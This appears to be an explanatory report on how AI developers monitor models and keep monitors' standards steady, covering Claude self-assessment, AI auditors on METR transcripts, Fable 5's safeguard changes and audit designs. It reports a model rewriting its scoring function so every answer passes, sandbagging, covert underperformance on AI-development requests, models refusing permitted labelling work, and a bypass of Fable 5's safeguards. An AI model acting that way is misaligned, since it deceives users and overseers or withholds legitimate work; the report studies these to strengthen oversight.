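Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 go through everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. They would not have seen any misuse that Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that other gaps existed, and raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

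### How Claude assesses its own conversations

Anthropic also monitors what its customers do with Claude. In one method, used since June 2026, Claude assesses each conversation right after replying. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that the system adds a short hidden instruction for Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

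Using Claude to monitor conversations takes little extra computation because the computer still has the conversation in its working memory. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, it adds less than 2% to the computation, whereas some separate classifiers use almost a quarter of a system's computing power. Claude doesn't block anything at this stage. The method was much less effective as a live filter, reducing the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%.

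Each night, the system groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team. Grouping filters out many isolated mistakes. At a 1% false positive rate, an honest customer with 100 conversations a day would average one false flag a day. If the mistakes were independent, that customer would get three or more on only about 8% of days. In practice they won't be independent, because a toxicologist may ask innocent but alarming questions all day. A customer with 20 harmful conversations would get about 16 flags if Claude caught 78% of them, but someone with a single harmful conversation may never reach the safety team. The number of flags needed for escalation is therefore another threshold, and raising it would lower recall without any change to Claude.

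Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5's self-assessments with those of a stronger classifier. Self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated most urgent, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with another model, although 凤凰网 reports it as the share of potential violations caught. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 90% of real violations and self-assessment catches 78% of those. The recall of self-assessment is then between 70% and 80%, with the upper figure assuming that it also catches everything the stronger classifier missed. If the stronger classifier catches only 60%, the range is 47% to 87%. The false positive rate also depends on the stronger classifier, because a real violation that only self-assessment caught would count as a false positive.

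Self-assessment has found misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed, which is better evidence that it works. In one case, it flagged a single customer for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, it led the company to a group using Claude to automate romance scams. These cases don't show how much misuse all of the methods together still miss.

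### When a model supplies the corrections

Investigators' verdicts trained the monitor in the card fraud studies, but most of Claude's direct training for self-assessment came from another model. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos Preview read the safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. In a second stage, Claude practised and received scores on six things, including whether it flagged violations correctly and how close its priority rating came to the teacher's.

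A model that labels transcripts has advantages over the human reviewers in the experiments on attention and rare targets. Its attention doesn't fade over time, complaints from engineers don't change how it labels, and it can relabel last year's conversations under this year's rules, which would take people far too long. But if it misapplies a rule, it will probably do so in thousands of examples. If Claude learns the mistake from those examples, a test against the same model's labels would count Claude's mistake as correct.

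One experiment suggests that Claude learned more than a list of its teacher's verdicts. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, Claude's recall on the missing category barely fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. A large language model may therefore need very few examples of a new violation. This matters because, under the recall formula, random audits are practical only if one discovered miss helps the monitor catch many others. Larger models seem to perform better. At a 1% false positive rate, the smallest of four models tested caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%.

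Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers, so any error it inherited from its teacher could spread to monitors meant to provide a separate check. The teacher is a different and stronger model, so this isn't yet a closed loop like the one Taori and Hashimoto studied. It would become one if Anthropic trained future teachers on assessments like these without adding enough human labels.

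O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that if someone has persuaded Claude to help with something harmful, the same model then has to recognise the harm. A small separate classifier understands less of the conversation, but it hasn't been through the same persuasion. O'Shei expects companies to keep both, which Anthropic does.

Hall and Thompson note that when METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A reviewer with this habit would accept the agents' excuses, and its corrections would all push the monitor towards dismissing concerns.

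Human labels and users' reactions can provide an outside check on AI monitors. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then check whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's written rules for its models in these conversations. Sheahan also compared the models' severity ratings, from 0 to 7, with labels from human experts. The more capable models' ratings were closer to the experts' labels.

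Unhappy users, like cardholders who dispute a payment, can reveal violations that nobody flagged. But people don't complain when a violation helps them. In one conversation, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, probably as part of a romance scam. The method found it only because the user sounded distressed in the message, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. Developers would have the same problem with a coding agent that deletes a failing test, because the engineer may be pleased that the build passes.

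### Testing AI auditors against human labels

Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on transcripts from MALT, a METR collection of AI agents' work on programming and research tasks. In 2025, METR's reviewers had labelled some of these transcripts for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson repeated METR's test with two of the original auditors and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8.

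At a 5% false positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, some of which was easy to recognise. For example, all the auditors recognised it as cheating when OpenAI's o3 model changed the function that scored its work so that every answer would pass, and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. The best auditors caught about 80% of the sandbagging, but those examples were more artificial, because researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then removed that instruction from its written reasoning. Auditors may do better or worse on a model that underperforms without being told to.

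The harder Hall and Thompson tried to catch every case, the more false alarms they got. They concluded that the auditors they could test weren't practical where it is essential to catch nearly every violation, but were extremely useful for estimating how common violations are. An estimate doesn't require every flag to be right if the error rates are known:

share of runs that are violations = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

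Suppose an auditor has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and flags 6.5% of runs. The formula gives 1.5/75, so 2% of the runs are violations. Then suppose retuning halves the auditor's recall to 40% and nobody notices. The agents behave exactly as before, but the auditor flags 5.7% of runs, and the formula with the old error rates gives 0.9%, so the agents appear to have cut their violations by more than half.

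OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment among the ways the company measures whether its models behave as intended. This is sensible, since monitoring covers real work that no prepared test does. But fewer flags then make the model look better as well as saving reviewers' time, which gives a developer another reason to prefer them. The measurement is reliable only if somebody keeps checking the monitor's recall.

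MALT could help as a reference set because its labels came from people and don't change. But it is public, so newer models may have seen some of it in training. Hall and Thompson also couldn't test Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, two of the strongest models, as auditors because both refused to label the transcripts, which shows that excessive caution in a model can hinder safety research too. The researchers suspected that a different prompt would have worked but kept METR's wording so that the results stayed comparable.

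### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

Many of Fable 5's users complained about too much caution. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, classifiers checked each request and visibly sent risky ones about biology or computer security to a weaker model. Fable 5 answered requests about advanced AI development itself, but deliberately less well and without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

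In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) collected the reactions. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called the secrecy "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the limits would hinder people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but said the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped the company could tune them over time.

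Within a day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the hidden limits visible. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers, and promised to reduce them as fast as possible. Making the limits visible should also help Anthropic refine the classifiers, because users can't report a false positive they don't know about. A company that hides its limits gets fewer complaints but also loses the corrections it could have drawn from them, as Facebook did when it put obstacles in the way of reporting hate speech.

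Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately made the classifiers strict enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before the launch.

The next change made the classifiers stricter. On 12 June, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards. Anthropic argued that weaker models could do everything the researchers had got Fable 5 to do, but it trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag more harmless coding and debugging.

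In August, Anthropic loosened the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that after the change, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often in the company's tests. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules to specify in detail which harmless uses are exempt, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

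| Date in 2026 | Change to Fable 5's safeguards | Reason Anthropic gave | Effect it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with a wide safety margin | Misuse could be catastrophic | Almost all biology requests blocked |
| 10 June | Decision to make hidden limits visible | It had made "the wrong tradeoff" | Possibly more false positives |
| 30 June | Stricter security classifier | Reported bypass | Technique blocked over 99% of the time, more harmless coding flagged |
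| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | Too many harmless requests blocked | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to the weaker model |

The August change looks more like recalibration than drift or capture. Anthropic had said in June that it was blocking more than it wanted to, and it announced the change and explained how it was made. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could serve good or bad ends, but it didn't publish the share of such requests that the old and new versions missed. Those figures are more important because Anthropic also had a commercial motive, since customers were paying for a model that kept handing their questions to a weaker one, though that motive doesn't make the change wrong.

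For computer security, outsiders have a more detailed standard for judging the classifiers. Anthropic has published four categories of request, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. It intends to block the two most dangerous categories and allow most requests in the other two, blocking some as a safety margin. If a future version blocks less debugging but just as much ransomware, the margin has shrunk and the standard is the same. The standard has loosened if the classifiers start allowing requests to develop new exploits, which belong to the second most dangerous category. Anthropic says that the classifiers may change in response to feedback, and it was still trying to reduce false positives on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

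### The case for fewer false positives

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has predicted that the company would reduce its monitors' false positives and accept more misses as a result. OpenAI has an incentive to do this because its agents work for its own researchers. False flags interrupt the people who build the models, and they can complain directly to the colleagues who tune the monitor. No similar group pushes for fewer misses until one causes an incident. But OpenAI has already had such an incident, and its rule to pause when in doubt and its random 5% sample both make misses less likely to go unnoticed.

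Even if Irving is right, the change could be an improvement. A flag does no good if the person who receives it has stopped paying attention. Ignoring flags that people would have needed no monitor to find,

share of violations dealt with = monitor's recall × share of flagged violations that reviewers recognise

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of violations, but its reviewers are so tired of false alarms that they recognise only 60% of the violations it flags. They then catch 54% of all violations. If a stricter threshold cuts the monitor's recall to 75%, but the shorter queue lets reviewers recognise 90% of flagged violations, they catch about 68%. At that threshold, they catch more violations than before as long as they recognise more than 72% of those flagged.

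Research on rare targets supports part of this argument, because people recognise a larger share of violations when they are more common in the queue. The argument applies especially well to urgent alerts. A team that gets false pages every night will soon assume that the next one is false too and look for a quick reason to dismiss it.

But a developer shouldn't assume that fewer false positives will make its reviewers take flags more seriously. It can measure their attention by planting known violations in the queue before and after changing the threshold. Without that measurement, the assumption is about as hard to check as U.S. Bank's theory that suspicious customers would eventually cross the threshold. Improving the monitor is better than changing the threshold because it can reduce false positives without adding misses, as Anthropic says it did in August.

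### What outsiders would need to see

Outsiders would first need a dated record of every change to the monitor, including edits to prompts and suppression rules, to tell recalibration from drift. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older statement, mentions rules and thresholds "that we continually refine" and says that staff regularly audit the classifiers. A list of those refinements, with the reason for each and the team that requested it, would show whether someone decided to change the standard or it shifted through an accumulation of small edits.

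They would also need results from the old and new versions of the monitor on the same activity. Suppose flags fall from 2,088 a day in January to 1,100 in June. If January's monitor would still raise 2,000 flags a day on June's runs, the agents have hardly changed and the new monitor accounts for nearly all of the fall. Reviewers can then sample the 900 daily runs that only the old version flags. If two out of 200 turn out to be violations, the new version misses about nine violations a day that the old one would have flagged. Reading 200 runs takes about 17 hours at five minutes each, far less than a random audit would need to find nine misses. The comparison measures the effect of retuning, but it doesn't replace random audits because it can't reveal violations that both versions miss. It also requires the developer to keep old versions of its monitor working.

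In early 2026, Anthropic reported how often its internal monitors flagged simulated attacks, but not how many of those flags passed the later filters and reached a person. To judge the whole system rather than one layer, outsiders would need to know the share of test violations that people confirmed and the share of all activity that the monitors read. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) now includes an appendix on its internal monitoring, with evaluations and a list of limitations, so the company could publish at least some of this information regularly.

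Developers have a good reason not to publish a monitor's exact prompts, which would help anyone who wanted to avoid it, but they sometimes withhold more than they need to. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of part of the report, and Claude objected that the company had blacked out an entire incident when it could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

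Confidential access is one way around this. Rein and Kaufman saw OpenAI's code, monitor prompts and settings, and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They gave the company a 61-page report and published a shorter account. Their test covered the system at one moment, so it couldn't show whether OpenAI's standard was changing. They could find out by repeating the test a year later with the same cases and access to the record of changes.

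## Trials of ways to hold a monitor's standard steady

An organisation can try to keep its monitor's standard steady by working on the reviewers' judgments, the monitor's updates, or the incentives of the people who control both. Researchers have tried all three approaches, though seldom on monitors of AI agents. The strongest experiment took place in polluting factories in India.

### Reviewing before seeing the verdict

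In a blind first review, the reviewer records a verdict before seeing the monitor's score or explanation, and so can't copy the monitor's judgment. But the veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's suggestion followed it less often both when it was wrong and when it was right.

Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe a way to recover some of the good advice. They work at Meta on AI agents that answer customers for businesses, and on the language models that judge those conversations. The judge and a first reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, that label is final. Otherwise, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions.

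The table compares this combined workflow with the judge alone and people alone at recognising conversations in which the agent completed the customer's task.

| Agent and measure | Judge alone | People alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, precision | 66.7% | 51.3% | 71.4% |
| Agent A, recall | 53.8% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Agent B, precision | 55.8% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| Agent B, recall | 68.6% | 51.4% | 71.4% |

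The combination did best throughout, but Luo and Gao had no confidence intervals for these figures. The combination also added stronger reviewers for the hard cases, so the comparison can't show how much the blind first review contributed.

This design is harder to apply to a queue of flags. Reviewers already know that the monitor flagged every item, so hiding the score conceals only how high it was. Blinding them to the monitor's verdict requires mixing in unflagged items. If the developer in the running example added one unflagged run for every flag, review would take 348 hours a day instead of 174, and the share of violations in the queue would halve to about 2%, which would make them easier to overlook. Adding one unflagged run for every ten flags would take only 17 more hours a day, but reviewers would still know that ten in eleven items were flags.

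The rule for disagreements has a similar problem, because every dismissed flag is a disagreement with the monitor, so about 2,000 of the day's 2,088 flags would go to a second reviewer. The developer could instead send a random tenth of the dismissals, which would take about 17 hours a day to review. If the first reviewers wrongly dismissed nine of the 90 flagged violations, that sample would contain about one of them. Finding one violation by randomly reading runs that the original monitor didn't flag takes more than 800 hours. Second reviews of dismissals therefore take relatively little time to find reviewers' mistakes, although they can't reveal what the monitor missed.

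### Planting items with known answers

Airports test baggage screeners while they work. Software inserts the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then displays a notice that it was a test. Screeners see apparent threats more often and learn about misses they would otherwise never hear of. Planted items could give reviewers of AI agents the same feedback.

In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tested several ways to stop people from missing rare targets in laboratory searches. Most failed, but it helped to give people short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback on each answer. They then kept to a better standard during stretches with rare targets and no feedback.

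A few planted violations a day would hardly change how rare violations seem. Planting twenty a day would raise violations from 4.3% to 5.2% of the developer's queue. Raising them to 20% would take about 410 planted violations and 34 hours of review a day. Practice sessions would take less time, about 37 hours a week in total if each of the 22 reviewers did 20 practice items a week, half of them violations.

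Even twenty planted violations a day would be enough to measure how often the reviewers as a group recognise violations. They would see 100 in five days, and if they recognised 80, their true rate would probably be between about 71% and 87%. Measuring one reviewer that precisely would take about five months, because each would see only about one planted violation a day. The developer should also leave planted violations out of its statistics, or they would inflate the number of confirmed violations by up to a fifth.

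Luo and Gao put unannounced test items into their reviewers' normal queue and regularly test them on a set of conversations with trusted labels. The regular tests led to more than 70 reviewer reassignments. After investigations into drops in quality, reviewers' recall rose from 58% to 80% for failed conversations on one product, and from 24% to 81% for missing business information on another. These gains are large, but Luo and Gao had no control group, and an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one anyway.

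Reviewers may learn to spot the planted items. An airport's library of threat images is finite, and a pasted image may look slightly wrong. A planted agent transcript could mention a project nobody has heard of, or contain a violation more blatant than real ones. Reviewers would then catch nearly every planted violation but no more real ones than before, so the measured catch rate would be too high. They might also pay less attention to anything that didn't look like a test.

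A developer can check whether reviewers recognize planted items by occasionally asking them to guess which of the week's items were planted. If they do better than chance, the planted items need to be more realistic. One fix is to take a recent, harmless run and change a single step, so that the names, dates and writing style stay real. Old incidents also make convincing items, but there is a limited supply of them.

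### Choosing which unflagged items to audit

Planted items test the reviewers. To learn what the monitor misses, someone has to check items it didn't flag. The earlier recall formula suggests that repairing the monitor through random audits alone would require an impractically large sample. An audit that only measures misses can be much smaller, especially if the auditors group unflagged items by score and sample some groups more heavily.

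After the threshold rises in the running example, 30 violations remain among 99,730 unflagged runs. Twenty of them are among the 1,818 runs that score between the old threshold and the new one. If auditors read 200 runs from that band, which takes 17 hours, they should find about two violations. If they read 200 of the lower-scoring runs, they would have about a 2% chance of finding even one. They can combine the bands with

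estimated misses = sum over bands of (runs in the band / runs read) × violations found

Two violations in the upper band would give an estimate of 18 misses a day there, close to the true 20. U.S. Bank was doing roughly this in the below-threshold tests it later abandoned.

The lower band is harder to audit. If auditors read *n* random runs and find no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). Reading 3,000 low-scoring runs would take 250 hours, and even if auditors found no violations, the monitor could still be missing about 98 a day. OpenAI avoids this work by having a model read its random 5% sample, but that model may share the monitor's blind spots. A sensible compromise is to read many runs just below the threshold, where drift in the threshold shows up quickly, and a small random sample of everything else in case a new kind of violation becomes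 common.

### Weekly labels for Netflix's judge

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that Netflix uses to check AI-written explanations of why it recommends a title. The judge sends bad explanations back for rewriting, and the system drops any that still fail after three retries.

Netflix started with a reference set of about 900 explanations. Some were difficult cases that experts wrote by hand, some were AI-written examples close to the line between pass and fail, and some came from the real system. People had marked about 54% of them as failing, far more than they would in normal output. A set like this makes recall much easier to measure, because at the developer's base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 900 runs would contain only about one violation. But precision on such a set is a poor guide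 to precision in use. The developer's original monitor would score about 98% on the set, compared with 4% in use.

Each week during its online tests, Netflix also has at least three people rate about 300 new explanations and treats the majority verdict as the correct label. The sample has fixed shares of explanations that passed at once, passed after rewriting, or never passed, so people check the judge's approvals as well as its rejections. It favours newer titles, where the judge is most likely to make mistakes.

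Kong and colleagues then score the judge and each rater against the majority labels. They raise an alarm if, on any measure,

judge's score < average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

Suppose three raters score 88, 92 and 96. Their average is 92 and the standard deviation is 4, so the judge must score at least 84, two standard deviations below the average. The advantage over a fixed limit is that a week of unusually hard cases lowers the judge's minimum along with the raters' scores. But careless raters lower it too. If they score 72, 84 and 96, the judge needs only 60.

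When an alarm goes off, Netflix rewrites the judge's rubric using the enlarged reference set. A person must approve the new version before release, and the team keeps the old one in case it has to revert. During a five-week test with tens of millions of members, the judge never fell below the bar, so Netflix didn't have to rewrite the rubric. The test is good evidence that the judge held steady for those five weeks, but Netflix has tested its repair process only offline.

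The method requires at least 900 human ratings a week. That is manageable for one-sentence explanations, but rating agent transcripts at five minutes each would take 75 hours a week. Failures are also fairly common at Netflix, so 300 items contain plenty of them, while 300 of an AI developer's unflagged runs would usually contain none.

### Repeated audits of Meta's judge

Luo and Gao's experience shows why regular audits are worthwhile. Their judges had been in use for over a year, and each component looked acceptable when measured separately. But when the whole system was first audited, it did no better than chance at identifying conversations that failed because of the agent's own limitations.

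They measure this with the net detection rate, which is recall minus the false positive rate. A perfect judge scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. The first audit gave −0.022, and later ones gave 0.22, 0.33 and 0.55. The measure is useful because, if the error rates stay constant,

measured change in failures = net detection rate × true change

At 0.55, a real rise of 10 percentage points in failures shows up as a rise of 5.5 points, and at the first audit's level it would not have shown up at all.

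In one agent's audits, both the judge and the reviewers improved over four and a half months, then stayed mostly flat for ten weeks. After that, the reviewers' labels always matched the auditors'. Luo and Gao sensibly treat this as a measurement that had stopped working, though an organisation that saw only the agreement figure might have taken it for perfect reviewing. They don't give a cause, but auditors who had started to defer to the reviewers would produce the same result.

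### How a renewed reference set can carry drift

A reference set has to change, because agents get new tools and find new ways to break rules. But the people who label the new items apply the standard they hold at the time. Suppose a developer replaces a random quarter of its reference set every three months. After a year, about 32% of the original items remain. If reviewers have come to accept deleted tests, most of the set will now be labeled by a standard that counts deleted tests as harmless. A monitor that has learned to accept them from the reviewers' corrections will score well, and one that still applies the original rule will appear to raise too many false positives.

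Netflix's process could have this problem even though people label the sample every week. When reviewers keep finding a kind of bad explanation that the guidelines don't cover, experts revise the guidelines, and both the raters and the judge follow the new version. Kong and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one when the revision is a deliberate improvement. But the alarm measures only the gap between the judge and the raters, so it wouldn't go off if a revision made both too lenient.

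Luo and Gao renew one reference set using cases where reviewers and the judge disagreed, and keep a separate, unchanging set for testing new versions of the judge. Having both sets makes it possible to see when a new version improves on the renewed set but gets worse on the unchanging one, which means that either the standard has moved or the old labels were wrong.

To find out whether reviewers are inconsistent or their standard has drifted, the developer can put old items back into the queue without telling them. Suppose the reviewers judge 200 old items again and change 20 of the verdicts. If ten changes go each way, the reviewers are probably just inconsistent. If 18 go from violation to harmless and two go the other way, the standard has almost certainly become more lenient. The test takes about 17 hours. It doesn't show which standard is better, so someone with authority over the written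 rules still has to decide whether to accept the change as a recalibration or reverse it.

### Repairing a classifier within fixed limits

When new kinds of activity make a monitor less accurate, retuning it can fix one kind of mistake and create another. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested a repair method with explicit limits on both kinds of mistake. They tested it on safety classifiers, which label each exchange between a user and a chatbot as safe or unsafe.

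Their method leaves the classifier unchanged and adds two small models that take its internal activity as input. One estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. If the chance is above 50%, the system reverses the verdict. Separate models make sense because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless.

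The same estimates provide a warning without any new labels. If the system suddenly expects more of its verdicts to be wrong, it raises an alarm. The procedure is then as follows:

1. Collect 300 labels on recent traffic and update the two small models.
2. Test the update on 300 other labelled items.
3. Accept it if recall is no more than 5 percentage points below its level before the drift, and wrongful blocking no more than 5 points above.
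4. Otherwise collect another 300 labels and try again, up to four attempts in all.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 episodes of drift by adding ten kinds of harmful content that the small models had never seen, ten times each. The procedure succeeded in 79 episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt, and used a median of 600 labels. It succeeded in 87 when given as many labels as the data could supply, but the other 13 never passed.

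A repair counted as successful if the update passed the test, even if it improved nothing. Recall rose in only 44 of the 79 successful repairs, and the median change was 1.4 points. With 300 test items, the recall estimates had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, which is large relative to the 5-point tolerance. If true recall had fallen by 8 points and the standard error was 5, the update would still pass about a quarter of the time. A larger test set would reduce this error, and labels for it cost no more than labels for training.

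The last resort for episodes that don't pass is fine-tuning, which trains the classifier itself further. Sandoval and Topcu tried this on one of the failed episodes in five training runs. Recall rose by an average of 6.3 points, but four of the five versions broke the limit on wrongful blocking. After another 300 labels and an update of the small models, all five met both limits on a large test set. One episode is too few to tell how often fine-tuning causes this problem, but an organisation that measured only recall could have released a worse monitor and called it an improvement.

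A gate also needs to compare every version with the original standard. If it compares each version only with the previous one and tolerates a loss of 5 percentage points, recall can fall from 90% to 70% over four releases even though each release passes.

Sandoval and Topcu simulated one new kind of harm after another, and something similar happened to the alarm. After each repair, they added the latest harmful content to what the alarm treated as normal traffic. In one series, such content eventually made up more than half of that traffic. In two of the five series, the alarm never went off when a further kind of harm arrived. Nobody collected labels without an alarm, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the classifier was detecting the new harm.

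In the single-harm tests, the alarm went off every time, but typically only when the new content made up about 11.5% of traffic. It also went off in 14 of the 90 tests with no drift. In the running example, all violations together make up 0.1% of runs, so a new kind could go unnoticed indefinitely.

The study also left out human reviewers. A small language model, GPT-5-Nano, produced the labels by applying the written policy, and its standard stayed the same throughout. The results show that a monitor can often keep up with changing activity if the labels follow a steady standard. If human reviewers had supplied the labels and their standard had drifted, the same gate would have approved updates that followed the drift.

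### Retraining on users' verdicts

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool that lets users retrain a monitor, but only if a fixed test improves. The tool compares each prompt with example sentences of good and bad behaviour to look for signs that a coding agent is slipping into bad habits. Users can mark each alert as right or wrong.

At the next retraining, the tool multiplies the weight of each example of bad behaviour by 0.7 if it contributed to a wrong alert and by 1.1 if it contributed to a right one. It adopts the changes only if its AUC on 100 fixed prompts rises by more than 0.005, rejects them if AUC falls by more than 0.01, and marks results in between as marginal.

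The multipliers tend to reduce the number of alerts. An example that is right three times and wrong once ends up with 93% of its original weight (1.1³ × 0.7), and only examples that are right at least 79% of the time keep their weight. At the 4% precision of the developer's original queue, nearly every example would soon fall to the minimum weight. That may suit a tool whose users will switch it off if it annoys them, but in a safety monitor it would build in a bias towards the fewer alerts that busy people want.

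The choice of test therefore matters a great deal. With 50 good prompts and 50 bad ones, AUC is the share of the 2,500 good-bad pairs that the tool ranks correctly. A rise of just over 0.005 means 13 more correct pairs, which can happen when a single prompt moves past 13 of the opposite kind. AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold, as the hospital simulations showed, so a gate for a monitor should check recall and false positives at the threshold in use.

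Wang also used the test prompts to improve the tool. After Wang added ten examples based on the tool's mistakes to the set, AUC on the test prompts rose from 0.84 to 0.92, but Wang warns that the higher figure doesn't predict performance elsewhere. On prompts from real coding sessions, AUC was 0.83. The retraining loop has run only on artificial alerts, and Wang hasn't measured whether many users will bother to label alerts.

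The tool keeps a tamper-evident log of changes to its examples, which would be useful in any monitor. At U.S. Bank, such a log would have preserved a record of what changed and when, though nothing can force people to write down an honest reason.

### Auditors who don't depend on the company they audit

Better tests won't stop capture if the people who run them gain from a particular result. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured the pollution and reported it to the regulator. Factories chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. Proper measurements would have cost more than that, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

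The experiment covered 473 factories around two cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
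- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory met the limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

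The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at factories under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors joining the scheme.

The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest sites, which the regulator punished most severely. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

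Because the factories got all the parts at once, the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. There is some evidence that the bonus mattered, since reported pollution jumped at the new-system factories just when accuracy began to affect pay. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For instance, repeat measurements alone would do little while auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

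In a similar scheme for AI developers, a common fund might pay outside reviewers and assign them to companies at random, and a second team might re-check a fifth of their verdicts. Re-checking would be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because a transcript doesn't change between the first reading and the second. But pollution has a legal limit and can be measured with an instrument, while two honest reviewers can disagree about whether an agent broke a rule. Paying reviewers for accuracy would then mean paying them to agree with the second team, even when it is wrong.

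The bigger difference is that Gujarat's auditors wrote false reports, whereas U.S. Bank's managers restricted which alerts their investigators saw. The investigators seem to have judged those alerts honestly. Independent reviewers who received only the flags from a captured monitor would truthfully report that they had found little. They would need the right to draw their own samples from all of the agents' activity, including activity the monitor never reads.

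Truthful reports also worked in Gujarat because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the factories. A developer's reviewers would need a regulator, an insurer or a board with comparable power. The fee per audit nearly doubled, not counting the repeat measurements. That increase is a small expense for a factory but would be a larger one for a company whose agents complete 100,000 runs a day.

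### What European and American rules require

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that keep learning after they go on sale or into use. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence a system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take suitable measures against any such loop.

The rule isn't in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as hiring and access to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030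 regardless.

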